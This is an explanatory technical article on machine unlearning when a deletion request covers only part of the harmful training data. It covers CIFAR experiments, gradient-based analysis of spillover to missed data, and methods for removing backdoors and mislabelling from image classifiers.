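# Machine unlearning when the forget set misses part of the harmful data

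## What a deletion request covers and what it misses

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. The term dates from 2015, when the computer scientists Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang described systems that could forget particular data on demand. Privacy law prompted most of the early work, in particular the right to be forgotten in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026, *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*). Erasing a person's record from a company's database does not change a model already trained on that record. Researchers have since applied the same techniques to copyrighted books, mislabelled or poisoned samples, and knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

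Training on a data set D adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower the loss, a measure of how far the model's answers are from the correct ones. A deletion request singles out some of the examples, which form the forget set, F. The rest form the retained set, R = D ∖ F. The surest way to honour the request is to discard the model and train a new one from scratch on R, since F then has no influence on the new model. Retraining a large model takes so much computation that most researchers look for a faster procedure, one that starts from the existing weights and gets close to the result of retraining.

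"Close" has a formal meaning. Training is partly random (the initial weights vary, and so does the order of the examples), so retraining on R gives a distribution over possible models. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, set out the usual definitions. Unlearning is exact if its output has the same distribution as a model retrained on R, and approximate if the distance between the two distributions stays below some tolerance τ. One common choice of distance comes from differential privacy, a mathematical standard for limiting how much any single record can affect a result. For every set S of possible models it requires

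Pr[unlearned model ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model ∈ S] + δ

and the same inequality with the two models swapped. Small values of ε and δ mean that the two are hard to tell apart.

This definition requires the model to lose only the extra performance that came from training on the forget set, so the model may still do well on that set. For example, a model retrained without one photograph of a cat will probably still recognise the cat in it, because it learned about cats from other photographs.

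### Gradient ascent and fine-tuning

Two simple methods serve as baselines in nearly every experiment. Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set. It minimises

L = −(1/|F|) · Σ ℓ(f(x), y), summed over the examples (x, y) in F,

where f(x) is the model's answer to the input x, y is the correct label and ℓ is the loss on a single example. Because of the minus sign, minimising L drives the loss on the forget set up. The usual loss has no ceiling, so the procedure has no natural stopping point and will ruin the model if it runs for long enough. In practice people keep it short and gentle. The published code of Zhu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Class Label and the Target Concept in Machine Unlearning*, runs gradient ascent on an image classifier for five passes over the data, with steps a hundredth the size of those it uses for fine-tuning.

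Fine-tuning on the retained set is further training of the ordinary kind:

L = (1/|R|) · Σ ℓ(f(x), y), summed over the examples (x, y) in R.

The formula for fine-tuning does not include the forget set. The method relies on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to get worse at data they are no longer trained on. In *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning a small image network took about 6% as long as retraining it, and gradient ascent took about 2%.

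Both methods also assume that the data is correctly divided into F and R. If an example that should be removed is in R, gradient ascent leaves it out of the calculation, and fine-tuning trains on it again.

### Why the list comes up short

Most benchmarks supply the forget set. In practice, somebody has to compile it, usually without the information needed to do it properly. A person who discovers that a chatbot can recite their personal details can list the details they want gone, but they can't observe which ones the model memorised, as Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confess What You Know*. A developer who audits a training set for corrupted samples may find only some of them. A publisher can easily name a song, but the text that lets a model reproduce it is scattered across the training corpus in copies, quotations and reviews. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah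 and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem.

All these cases require distinguishing the data a request names from the data that should be removed. The target data, T, is all the training data that should be removed, whether or not anyone has named it. False-retain data, T ∖ F, is the part of the target data missing from the forget set. Zhu and colleagues call it "false retaining data" in the slides for their 2026 conference paper. The rest of the retained set, D ∖ T, is true retained data, which the model should keep. An unlearning method receives the two mixed together, with nothing to distinguish them. The identified fraction, |F|/|T|, is the share of the target data that the forget set contains.

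### A worked example: boys, girls and people

CIFAR-100, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs, is a convenient example because each image is labelled with both a class and a broader superclass. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 100 classes, each with 500 training images and 100 test images, grouped into 20 superclasses of five. The superclass "people" contains the classes baby, boy, girl, man and woman.

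Suppose someone asks to delete the classes "boy" and "girl" but aims to remove all images of people. The forget set then contains 1,000 of the 2,500 target images, so the identified fraction is 40%. The other 1,500 images, which show babies, men and women, are false-retain data. They make up only about 3% of the 49,000 retained images, so someone checking retained images at random would have to look at about 33, on average, to find one.

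Zhu and colleagues use this split, and a simpler one on CIFAR-10, a sister data set with ten classes and 5,000 training images in each. There the forget set is "automobile" and the target is "vehicle". CIFAR-10 has no official superclasses, so they paired the classes by hand: automobile with truck, but airplane with bird and ship with horse. "Vehicle" therefore means cars and trucks only, and the identified fraction is one half. (The counts in the actual runs are probably about a tenth lower than these. The published code sets the size of the automobile forget set at 4,500, presumably because some images are held back for validation. The proportions come out the same.)

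### Two models to compare with

When the request is incomplete, "retraining without the data" can mean two things. The request-only reference is a model trained from scratch on D ∖ F, which in the example is 49,000 images, including all the babies, men and women. The full-removal reference is trained from scratch on D ∖ T, the 47,500 images with no people in them.

Triantafillou and colleagues argue that the field uses one name for two different problems. They propose "untraining" for matching the request-only reference, and would keep "unlearning" for matching the full-removal reference when starting from a forget set that holds only some representative examples. The two problems are the same if the forget set contains the whole target, but can otherwise differ greatly. For example, a forget set might contain only typical examples, which the model would have got right even without training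 on them. Leaving the model unchanged then nearly solves untraining, while removing the concept behind those examples would take a large change to the weights.

Yoon and colleagues instead want "machine unlearning" to refer solely to the request-only goal, with the baseline always a model retrained without a precisely specified forget set. A method could meet that definition perfectly and still leave the effect of all 1,500 missed images in place. They reason that wider goals, such as forgetting an author or a dangerous skill, depend on a policy decision about where the target ends, which no data set can settle.

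The worry is fair, and it applies to this example. "Boy" and "girl" fit the target "children" as well as they fit "people". If the target is "children", the request has missed only the 500 babies, and the men and women belong in the retained data. Triantafillou and colleagues accept that a partial forget set does not determine the concept it came from. They also accept that some very general abilities, such as detecting edges in an image, may have no natural set of training examples whose absence would define removal.

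Still, if a request is meant to remove something harmful, the request-only reference is a poor standard of success, because that model was trained on the harmful examples that nobody named. The full-removal reference is a better standard. An experimenter who built the split can train it, but a developer with an incomplete list cannot, because they don't know which other examples to leave out.

### Four ways the labels can line up

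Zhu and colleagues separate two complications, one of which is missing data. They describe an unlearning task by three "label domains", which are the levels of detail at which the forgetting data, the model's output and the target concept are each divided into categories. Two domains can match, or one can be finer than the other, which they write as ≺. When the forget set is always "boy" and "girl", this gives four cases.

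| Case | Label domains | Model sorts images into | Target | False-retain data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All matched | data = model = target | 100 classes | boy, girl | none |
| Target mismatch | data = model ≺ target | 100 classes | people | 1,500 images |
| Model mismatch | data = target ≺ model | 20 superclasses | boy, girl | none |
| Data mismatch | data ≺ target = model | 20 superclasses | people | 1,500 images |

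All matched is the conventional setting. The request is complete, and the model has separate labels for the things it is supposed to forget.

In model mismatch, the request is also complete, but the model has only the label "people". The images of babies, men and women are now true retained data that look like the target and share its label. True retained data whose features resemble the target's are called legitimate neighbours, and the difficulty is preserving the model's performance on them.

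Target mismatch and data mismatch are the two cases with false-retain data. The missed images are identical in both, but the model's original training differs. In target mismatch the model was trained to tell a boy from a man, while in data mismatch it was trained to give both the same answer.

The two references can score very differently in these experiments. For model mismatch, Zhu and colleagues trained a 20-superclass network from scratch without the boys and girls. It still classified 88.22% of the boy and girl images correctly as "people", because it had learned what people look like from the babies, men and women. That is the right outcome for model mismatch. But the same network is also the request-only reference for data mismatch, where the aim is to remove people altogether. There, the same score is a failure, since the full-removal reference scores 0%.

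Zhu and colleagues' scheme leaves out requests broader than the target, which they consider impractical because users or internal examiners are more likely to identify too little than too much. That seems premature. Kim and colleagues treat over-broad requests as a realistic problem for language models, because people who cannot see what a model memorised will also ask it to forget things it never learned. In Zhu and colleagues' main experiments, the data missing from the forget set also comes in whole classes. An audit would leave a less tidy split, since the found and missed samples could easily have the same label. An appendix extends the scheme to forget sets smaller than a class, but most of the evidence comes from the four cases above.

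### How to score the result

The scores in these experiments come largely from Jia and colleagues, and some of them need care once the request is incomplete.

**Accuracy on the target data** is the share of T that the model still classifies correctly after unlearning. Zhu and colleagues call it "unlearning accuracy", so for them a low number means more forgetting. Jia and colleagues use the same name for one minus the accuracy on the forget set, so a high number means more forgetting. To compare tables from the two papers, readers have to subtract one paper's figures from 100%. Under either definition, the right value is whatever the reference model scores, which can be 0% or 88%, so the extreme value isn't automatically the best.

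In the two cases with false-retain data, this score also mixes the images the request named with the ones it missed. If a method did exactly what the request asked, making a 100-class model forget every boy and girl and nothing else, the model would score about 60% on the "people" target, because 1,500 of the 2,500 images would be untouched.

**Accuracy on true retained data** measures what the model has kept. Jia and colleagues assume a complete request and compute it over everything outside the forget set. With an incomplete request, a model would score higher for still recognising the false-retain data, so those images have to be excluded. **Test accuracy** is the same measurement on images held back from training. For the class-level "people" task on CIFAR-100, the full-removal reference scores 97.85% on true retained data and 73.72% on test data.

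**Membership inference** tests whether an outsider could tell that an example was in the training set. *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes a typical version. The tester trains a small classifier to separate retained examples ("members") from test examples ("non-members") using the model's confidence in its predictions, then runs the classifier on the data the model was supposed to forget. The score is the share of that data classified as non-members, so a higher score means fewer traces of training.

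This is the least dependable of the scores. *The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning* (2025) reports that one common variant did little better than guessing, and that adding or removing a few samples, which moved the ratio of training to test examples slightly away from one, could push the result to 0 or 1. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that when a request is incomplete, the attack may find no trace of the forget set yet succeed on other examples of the same kind that stayed in training. Running it on the forget set alone does not test the false-retain data.

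**The gap** is the average absolute difference between the unlearned model and the reference across these four scores: target accuracy, retained accuracy, test accuracy and membership inference. Zhu and colleagues always measure it against the full-removal reference. For fine-tuning in the all-matched case on CIFAR-100, the four differences are 0.67, 1.53, 3.69 and 0 percentage points, which gives a gap of 1.47. Because the gap is an average, it can obscure a single large failure. A method that left target accuracy 40 points too high but matched the reference on the other three scores would have a gap of 10, the same as a method that was 10 points off on all four.

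## How shared features decide whether the missed data is damaged or survives

Gradient ascent uses only the forget set, but it also affects the missed images because a network uses the same weights for every input. Any weight change that raises the loss on photographs of boys and girls can also change the model's answers for babies, men and women. The size and direction of that change depend on how the model represents the two groups.

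### The effect of one step

Write ℓ(z; θ) for the loss on an example z when the model has weights θ. The gradient ∇ℓ(z) is a list of slopes, one for each weight, giving how fast the loss on z rises as that weight increases. One step of gradient ascent on a forget-set example f moves the weights a short way along its gradient:

θ′ = θ + η ∇ℓ(f)

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. If the step is small, the loss on any other example q changes by roughly q's own slopes times the distances the weights have moved:

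ℓ(q; θ′) − ℓ(q; θ) ≈ ∇ℓ(q) · (θ′ − θ) = η ∇ℓ(q) · ∇ℓ(f)

The dot is the inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. It is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they oppose each other. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, derive the same rule, with the sign reversed, for ordinary training steps and extend it to averages over many examples. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, apply the same inner product to language models.

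A linear model shows how features enter the rule. Its output is w·x, where x is the feature vector and w the weights, and its loss is ½(w·x − y)², where y is the target. The gradient is (w·x − y)x, the model's error times the feature vector. Suppose the forget set has one example, with features (1, 0), and misses two others, a near one at (0.9, 0.4) and a far one at (0.1, 1). If the output is too high by 1 on all three, each example's gradient equals its feature vector and each loss is 0.5. One ascent step on the forget set with η = 0.1 adds (0.1, 0) to the weights.

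| Example | Features | Inner product with forget example | Predicted rise in loss | Actual rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.100 | 0.105 |
| Near, missed | (0.9, 0.4) | 0.9 | 0.090 | 0.094 |
| Far, missed | (0.1, 1) | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The difference grows with more steps. After ten, the loss has risen from 0.5 to about 3.4 on the forget-set example and about 3.0 on the near example, while the loss on the far example has reached only 0.7.

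Whether the loss rises or falls depends on the errors as well as the features. If the output on the near example had been too low, that example's gradient would have pointed the other way and the first step would have reduced its loss. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, analyze the average effect in linear regression with random noise in the data. They use ascent to unlearn one example and compare the result with a model retrained without it. The errors on two examples are about as likely to have opposite signs as the same sign, so the first-order effects roughly cancel. The remaining excess loss is proportional to the square of the inner product of the features. By that formula, the near example above would have 81 times as much excess loss as the far one.

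Chen and colleagues derive the condition under which even a more careful method can't avoid this spillover. If every step must raise the loss on the forget set by at least 60% of the most that a step of that length could achieve, harm to the other data is unavoidable once the cosine of the angle between the two gradients exceeds 0.8. The cosine is 0.91 for the near example and 0.10 for the far one, so even a method built to protect retained data would damage the near example, but it could leave the far one unharmed. Like Dolgova and Stich, Chen and colleagues treat such damage as undesirable because they assume that the retained set holds only data worth keeping. For false-retain data, however, the damage is desirable, and there may be too little of it.

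### Representation gravity

In a deep network, the relevant features are the ones it has learned. A feature representation is the vector of internal activations that encodes an input, usually read from the layer just before the output. Zhu and colleagues use "representation gravity" for the tendency of data with similar representations to change together during gradient ascent.

They measure it with two quantities. One is the distance d(h(x), h*) between an image's feature representation h(x) and the centre h* of the forget set's representations. The other is how much the loss on the image has changed after t steps of ascent:

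I(x) = |ℓ(x; θ) − ℓ(x; θₜ)|

where θ is the original model and θₜ the partly unlearned one. If gravity holds, images with a small distance have a value of I close to the forget set's own.

The 2024 version of their paper states this as two propositions. Proposition 3.1 says that if a target image missed by the request lies farther from h* than every image in the forget set, the change in its loss differs from the forget set's average change by more than some constant ζ₁. Proposition 3.2 concerns a model trained on broad labels, such as "people". If an image shares the forget set's label and lies no farther from h* than the farthest image with that label, its loss changes by an amount within ζ₂ of the forget set's average change, whether or not anyone wants the image removed.

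These propositions are closer to formalised observations than to theorems. Zhu and colleagues give no values for ζ₁ and ζ₂, and without them the propositions rule out almost nothing, because a large enough ζ₂ makes the second one true of any model. The distance condition in Proposition 3.2 doesn't narrow the claim either, since every training image with the label meets it by definition. The support comes from experiments in which Zhu and colleagues ran gradient ascent on a model trained on classes and one trained on superclasses, and tracked loss and accuracy separately for the forget set, the data related to it and everything else. Loss and accuracy followed those of the forget set most closely in the groups closest to it in feature space.

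The 2026 version reportedly replaces the propositions with a bound. After a small ascent step on one group of examples, the difference between that group's loss and another's can grow by at most an amount proportional to the average feature distance between the groups, plus a smaller correction. The losses of close groups therefore have to move together. The losses of distant groups may or may not drift apart, so the bound can't guarantee that distant missed data survives.

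Dolgova and Stich found a similar pattern when they used gradient ascent to make a handwritten-digit classifier unlearn the nines. Compared with a model retrained without the nines, the unlearned model lost more accuracy on digits whose feature representations were closer to those of the nines.

However, classes that people group together may not be close in feature space. Zhu and colleagues repeated the ascent for every superclass in CIFAR-100, each time naming two of its five classes in the forget request, and listed the ten classes whose accuracy changed most. For some superclasses, the list did not include all the classes that the request had missed. They attribute this to categories that overlap in meaning, such as "aquatic mammals" and "fish". A network may well encode a dolphin more like a shark than like a beaver, although dolphins and beavers are both in "aquatic mammals".

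### What happens to the missed classes

In their main experiments, Zhu and colleagues ran the "people" and "vehicle" tasks on ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network. Full removal would leave 0% accuracy on the target in every row below. The last column is an estimate from the published averages.

| Model trained on | Data set | Method | Accuracy on whole target | Estimated accuracy on missed classes |
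|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine classes | CIFAR-100 | Fine-tuning | 58.18% | 97% |
| Fine classes | CIFAR-100 | Gradient ascent | 21.38% | 35% |
| Fine classes | CIFAR-10 | Fine-tuning | 50.43% | 100% |
| Fine classes | CIFAR-10 | Gradient ascent | 40.82% | 81% |
| Superclasses | CIFAR-100 | Fine-tuning | 82.62% | 76% |
| Superclasses | CIFAR-100 | Gradient ascent | 6.00% | 5% |
| Superclasses | CIFAR-10 | Fine-tuning | 96.79% | 99% |
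| Superclasses | CIFAR-10 | Gradient ascent | 8.69% | 12% |

The estimates separate the missed classes from the named ones by using the named classes' own scores, which Zhu and colleagues report for complete requests. For the fine-class CIFAR-100 model, that score is 0.67% after fine-tuning and 1.33% after gradient ascent. If the named classes score the same when the target is "people", the accuracy m on the three missed classes after fine-tuning has to satisfy

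0.4 × 0.67 + 0.6 × m = 58.18

which gives m = 96.5%. The same sum for gradient ascent gives 34.7%. For the superclass models, the named classes' scores come from the model-mismatch runs.

The assumption about the named classes seems safe, because calculating the missed classes' accuracy from the retained accuracies instead gives the same figures to within about one percentage point in all eight rows. For example, when the target is only boys and girls, the other 98 classes count as retained and average 94.74% after gradient ascent. When the target is "people", the three missed classes are no longer retained, and the remaining 95 average 96.64%. For both averages to be right, the three missed classes must average about 34.6%.

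The 82.62% for fine-tuning the CIFAR-100 superclass model needs some caution because it comes from a single run, and the average over several runs was 90.79%, with a standard deviation of about 8 points. For the other seven rows, the averages over repeated runs were within two points of the figures shown.

On the fine-class models, fine-tuning barely affects the missed classes, as expected, since it trains on them. Gradient ascent has a large effect on the classes for babies, men and women but a modest one on trucks, even though the model never trained on any of these classes during unlearning.

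An additional experiment suggests roughly how the damage shrinks as the missed classes become less similar to the named ones. Zhu and colleagues widened the CIFAR-100 target from five classes of people to seven by adding the two next most similar classes, while still naming only two of the seven. Gradient ascent then left 38.03% accuracy on the target. Subtracting the contribution of the five classes of people puts the two added classes at about 80%, compared with 35% for the missed classes of people. The other 93 classes barely changed, averaging 97%.

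Naming fewer classes also helps the missed ones survive. With one class named instead of two, gradient ascent left 49.47% on the target rather than 21.38% for the fine-class model, and 15.91% rather than 6.00% for the superclass model. Some of this difference is probably due to fewer ascent steps, since the same number of passes over half as many images takes half as many steps. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the loss of information about the target.

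### Why the superclass model forgets the missed classes too

Gradient ascent leaves about 35% accuracy on the missed CIFAR-100 images in the fine-class model but only 5% in the superclass model. It does little other damage to the superclass model, whose accuracy on true retained data is 97.65%, less than a point below the full-removal reference. The superclass model's average gap from that reference is 2.43 points, compared with 8.86 for the fine-class model.

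Part of the explanation is how far apart the groups are in the model's feature space. Training a model to distinguish boys from men requires features that separate them, while training it to label both as "people" does not and tends to draw the two groups together. Zhu and colleagues measured the features and found that images of people were much more entangled in the superclass model.

The labels matter as well, and the first-order rule shows how. The last layer of a classifier turns the feature representation into a score for each label, and then turns the scores into probabilities. For the weights in that layer, the inner product of two gradients splits into two factors:

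∇ℓ(q) · ∇ℓ(f) = (h(q) · h(f)) × (e(q) · e(f))

Here h is an image's feature representation, and e is the model's error on that image, which is the list of predicted probabilities minus the correct answer (1 for the correct label and 0 for the others). The first factor measures how similar the two images' features are. It is never negative in a ResNet, because the final features are never below zero. The second factor compares the model's errors on the two images.

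If the fine-class model gives a photograph of a boy probabilities of 0.80 for "boy", 0.15 for "man" and 0.05 for everything else, the photograph's error list is (−0.20, 0.15, 0.05). A similar photograph of a man, with the first two probabilities swapped, has the error list (0.15, −0.20, 0.05). The inner product of the two lists is about −0.06, so in this layer a small ascent step on the boy's photograph reduces the loss on the man's. This happens because the step makes "boy" a less likely answer, and "boy" was the model's main mistake on the man's photograph.

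In the superclass model, both photographs have the correct label "people". If the model gives that label a probability of 0.95 for each, both error lists are (−0.05, 0.05), and their inner product is positive. The inner product is positive for any two images with the same label, because their errors have the same sign for every label. An ascent step that lowers the probability of "people" for the boy therefore lowers it for the man too, and the effect is stronger when their features are more similar.

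Feature distance alone therefore doesn't fully predict which missed data is damaged. In the fine-class model, the last layer would, at first, tend to protect the men and women who look most like the forget set, so their fall to 35% must have started elsewhere. All labels share the earlier layers, so a change there can damage several classes at once. Long runs of ascent also have effects that a one-step rule can't predict. For example, once the model starts to label boys as men, it may begin to label similar-looking women as men too. Zhu and colleagues' results don't show how much each of these two causes contributes.

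Dolgova and Stich used half of the couch images in CIFAR-100 as the forget set and left the other half in the retained data, so both halves had the same fine label. After gradient ascent, the model's accuracy was 68.6% on the forget half and 66.6% on the retained half. A model retrained without the forget half scored 47.4% and 99.7%, respectively. Dolgova and Stich treat the drop on the retained couches as damage, which is correct if the forget set included everything that was meant to be removed. If the aim was to remove every couch, unlearning affected the missed half almost the same way as the forget set, and the failure is that the model still recognised about two-thirds of the images in both halves.

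When features are shared in this way, unlearning can damage related data whether or not that data should be removed. The same gradient ascent run on the superclass model would be a serious failure if the babies, men and women were legitimate data that the model should keep.

### Removal, partial damage and survival

Missed data can end up in one of three states.

**Removal** means that the model behaves on the missed data as the full-removal reference does. After gradient ascent, the superclass models come close to the reference in accuracy, with 5% on the missed people and 12% on the trucks. Low accuracy doesn't establish removal, though, because a model could still encode people as a distinct group while mislabeling them.

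Gradient ascent on the fine-class models usually causes **partial damage**. The missed classes of people still score 35%, compared with 1% for guessing among 100 labels, so the model retains a good deal of what it learned about them. Membership inference also finds traces of the trucks. On the fine-class CIFAR-10 model, it classified 64.32% of all vehicle images as non-members, compared with 100% for the full-removal reference. If nearly all the automobiles counted as non-members, as they did when the request was complete, then only about 29% of the trucks did. A partly damaged model matches neither reference well, because it has lost accuracy that the request-only reference would keep but retains information that the full-removal reference would never have learned.

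Missed data usually survives fine-tuning, which leaves the missed classes at 97% or more in three of the four settings. The first-order rule also predicts that a missed example will survive any unlearning method if its gradient is nearly at right angles to the forget set's.

The difference between damage and removal matters most to a developer watching for spillover. A sharp rise in loss on some retained images suggests that the model represents them much like the forget set. Zhu and colleagues' method, TARF, uses that signal to look for missed data. But the rise doesn't establish that the images belong to the target or that the model has forgotten them. Images whose loss stays flat may be harmless, or they may be target data that the model represents differently from the forget set.

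## How training on the retained data keeps the harm in place

Gradient ascent alone degrades a model's general ability, so many methods combine it with training on the retained set. That training restores what the model learned from legitimate data, but it also restores what the model learned from false-retain data, because the method treats every retained sample as worth keeping.

### Push and pull on a missed sample

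Suppose a method does both in each step. Let g_F be the average gradient over the forget set and g_R the average over the retained set, with a and b controlling how much each counts:

θ′ = θ + η (a g_F − b g_R)

By the first-order rule, the loss on a missed sample q then changes by about

Δℓ(q) ≈ η [a ∇ℓ(q) · g_F − b ∇ℓ(q) · g_R]

The term with g_F is the push from gradient ascent, and the term with g_R is the pull from the retained set. Since q belongs to that set, the pull always includes the squared norm of q's gradient, divided by |R|. That quantity is never negative, so keeping q in the retained set helps lower its loss, whatever its features are. Other missed samples with similar gradients strengthen the pull, while true retained data can strengthen or weaken it. The loss on q rises when the push is larger than the pull and falls when it is smaller.

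The earlier linear model shows how much the outcome depends on the examples' features. Its forget set contains one example, with features (1, 0), and misses two others, a near one at (0.9, 0.4) and a far one at (0.1, 1). Suppose the two missed examples make up the whole retained set, and the method sums the gradients instead of averaging them.

| Missed example | Push | Pull from itself | Pull from the other missed example | Loss rises if |
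|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.9a | 0.97b | 0.49b | a > 1.6b |
| Far | 0.1a | 1.01b | 0.49b | a > 15b |

With a = b, the loss falls on both, so even the near example is safe.

The number of missed samples also matters, and its effect depends on whether the implementation sums or averages the gradients. In the extreme case, suppose every harmful sample, found or missed, has the same gradient, and true retained data has no net effect in that direction. If the method sums the gradients with a = b, the push is proportional to the number of found samples and the pull to the number of missed ones. The push then exceeds the pull only if more than half of the harmful samples were found, so it would fall short if a request identified 1,000 of 2,500 images of people. If the method averages over each set instead, the 1,500 missed images are only 3% of the retained set, and the push exceeds the pull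 as long as a is more than about 3% of b.

This balance shifts during unlearning. A well-trained model makes small errors on its training data, so the gradients and both forces start out small. As ascent raises the error on q, q's gradient grows, and so does the pull. The push has to stop eventually, because continuing it indefinitely would ruin the model. SCRUB, a popular method, alternates between moving away from the original model's answers on the forget set and staying close to them on the retained set. In one set of experiments described below, SCRUB ran for 1,000 steps and took forgetting steps only during the first 200. For the other 800, a was zero, so only the pull remained.

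Training on the missed samples can also bring back the behaviour that the model had just lost on the forget set. Once gradient ascent stops, each step on the retained data changes the loss on a forget-set example f by about −ηb ∇ℓ(f) · g_R. Every missed sample with a gradient similar to ∇ℓ(f) makes that change more negative.

Fine-tuning on the retained data has no step that pushes the model away from the harmful data, so it left the missed CIFAR classes almost intact. Retraining from scratch has no such step either. It discards the old weights but trains new ones on the same missed samples.

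### Corrective unlearning

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) described this problem for corrupted training data in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*. They imagine a developer who trains a model and then learns from an audit that someone tampered with or mislabelled some of the training samples. Checking every sample would be too expensive, so the audit covers a random part of the data and finds a representative subset of the corrupted samples. All the corrupted samples are the target data, and the ones the audit finds are the forget set.

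The aim is to repair the model's behaviour on the whole "affected domain", meaning every input that the corruption makes it get wrong, including inputs it never trained on. One kind of corruption is a backdoor, a hidden association between some pattern, the trigger, and a label of the attacker's choice. Its affected domain is every image that contains the trigger. If someone has mixed up the labels of two classes, the affected domain is every image of either class. Writing M_p for the model after unlearning with identified fraction p, and y for the true label of x, Goel and colleagues define

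corrected accuracy = Pr[M_p(x) = y | x is in the affected domain]

retain accuracy = Pr[M_p(x) = y | x is outside the affected domain]

Both accuracies should be high. When the task was to forget people, success meant low accuracy on the target, but here the harm is a wrong answer, so success means giving the right one. A model that replaces the attacker's label with a random one has forgotten the backdoor but still scores badly.

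Goel and colleagues suggest ranking methods by how large p must be before corrected accuracy reaches a fixed fraction, such as 90%, of the full-removal reference's. Retraining without the forget set is the gold standard only at p = 1, because at any lower p it produces the request-only reference instead of the full-removal one.

Unlearning from a complete list of the harmful data has a known solution, which is difficult because of the computation it takes. When the list is incomplete, the developer has to infer a harmful pattern from a sample of it, and no amount of computation guarantees that the sample is informative enough. Goel and colleagues cite learning theory results suggesting that the task may be impossible when the sample is small, the data has many dimensions and the corruption is hard to detect. In their main backdoor tests on CIFAR, the forget set holds at most 500 corrupted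 images, each consisting of 3,072 numbers.

### What happens when the audit finds 80%

Goel and colleagues tested both kinds of corruption on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and also tested the backdoor on PCam, a set of microscope images of lymph-node tissue labelled for the presence of cancer. In the main experiments, the backdoor affected 1% of the training data, which is 500 images in each CIFAR set. For the mislabelling, they swapped the labels of half the images in two similar classes. The classes were maple and oak trees in CIFAR-100, with 500 images mislabelled, and cats and dogs in CIFAR-10, with 5,000 mislabelled, or 10% of the data. They varied the identified fraction from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1.

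On the CIFAR backdoors, retraining did not help when the audit had found less than 80% of the corrupted images. Even 80% was not enough, although it left only 100 corrupted images among roughly 49,600 retained ones (0.2%). Fine-tuning, SCRUB and Bad Teacher also did poorly. Bad Teacher trains the model to imitate an untrained network on the forget set and the original model on everything else, so it teaches random answers on the forget set when the goal is to recover the correct ones.

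By contrast, retraining worked steadily better against the mislabelling as the audit found more of the wrong labels, probably because the retained data also contains correct labels for the same kind of image. In the CIFAR-100 test, 250 maple images keep their correct label and 250 are labelled "oak". If the audit finds 80% of the errors, 50 wrong labels remain alongside 250 correct ones, and a new model will tend to follow the majority. The retained data has no such counterexamples to the backdoor, since every remaining image with the trigger has the attacker's label, whether there are 500 of them or 100.

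*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) treats this difference as a second dimension of the problem, alongside the identified fraction. The dimension is statistical regularity, the degree to which the corrupted samples resemble one another. Random mislabelling has low regularity, confusion between two classes has more, and a backdoor has the most. A randomly mislabelled image that stays in the retained set gives the model one wrong answer to memorise and does no further damage. A few images with a shared trigger all push the model toward the same rule, which it then applies to every other image containing the trigger. Schoepf and colleagues found that retraining with an incomplete list had larger and more sudden drops as regularity increased.

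On PCam, retraining, fine-tuning and Bad Teacher again failed until the audit had found most of the corrupted data, but SCRUB performed well even when the audit had found only a small fraction of it. PCam has only two labels, so moving the model away from the wrong one automatically produces the right one. With ten classes, rejecting the wrong label doesn't determine the right one, and SCRUB no longer performed well.

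### Selective Synaptic Dampening

One method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, did remove the backdoor with just 10% of the corrupted images identified. *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2023) introduced the method, which takes no training steps. It finds weights that are unusually important to the forget set and shrinks them.

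It starts by measuring how sensitive the loss is to each weight θᵢ. The measure is the squared slope (∂ℓ/∂θᵢ)², averaged once over the forget set, giving I_F(i), and once over all the training data, giving I_D(i). Squaring stops positive and negative slopes from cancelling. The next step is to divide one average by the other:

rᵢ = I_F(i) / I_D(i)

A weight that is equally important for all images has a ratio rᵢ near 1. If rᵢ exceeds a threshold c, the method multiplies the weight by λ/rᵢ, unless that would enlarge it. The constant λ sets the overall strength. With c = 10 and λ = 5, for example, a weight with a ratio of 50 shrinks to a tenth of its value, and one with a ratio of 8 doesn't change.

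The retained data is used in this calculation only for comparison. No step lowers the loss on it, so b is zero and the missed samples can't restore what the dampening removes. If the forget set is a random sample of the corruption, its average sensitivity will be about the same whether the audit found 10% of the corruption or 100%. The average over all the training data doesn't depend on what the audit found, so roughly the same weights should stand out in both cases. If the audit found only the most obvious cases, however, different weights could stand out.

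The same method gave no improvement on the mislabelling, however much of it the audit had found. Goel and colleagues looked at the distribution of ratios to see why. A few weights in the backdoored model had extreme ratios, as high as about 800, while none in the model trained on mislabelled data reached 200. A backdoor links one pattern to one label, and a small group of weights can store that link. Confusion between cats and dogs seems to be spread across many weights that the model also needs to tell animals apart.

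Selective Synaptic Dampening also lowered overall accuracy substantially. The table gives the retain accuracy before unlearning and each method's change in percentage points, averaged over the identified fractions.

| Method | Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | Backdoor, CIFAR-100 | Mislabelling, CIFAR-10 | Mislabelling, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 90.52% | 73.79% | 92.36% | 74.35% |
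| Retraining | +0.75 | +0.23 | +0.44 | −0.01 |
| Fine-tuning | +0.97 | +0.40 | +0.79 | +0.31 |
| Bad Teacher | +0.29 | +0.02 | +0.23 | −0.04 |
| SCRUB | +0.69 | +0.09 | −3.27 | −0.06 |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening | −8.94 | −3.25 | −1.63 | −5.43 |

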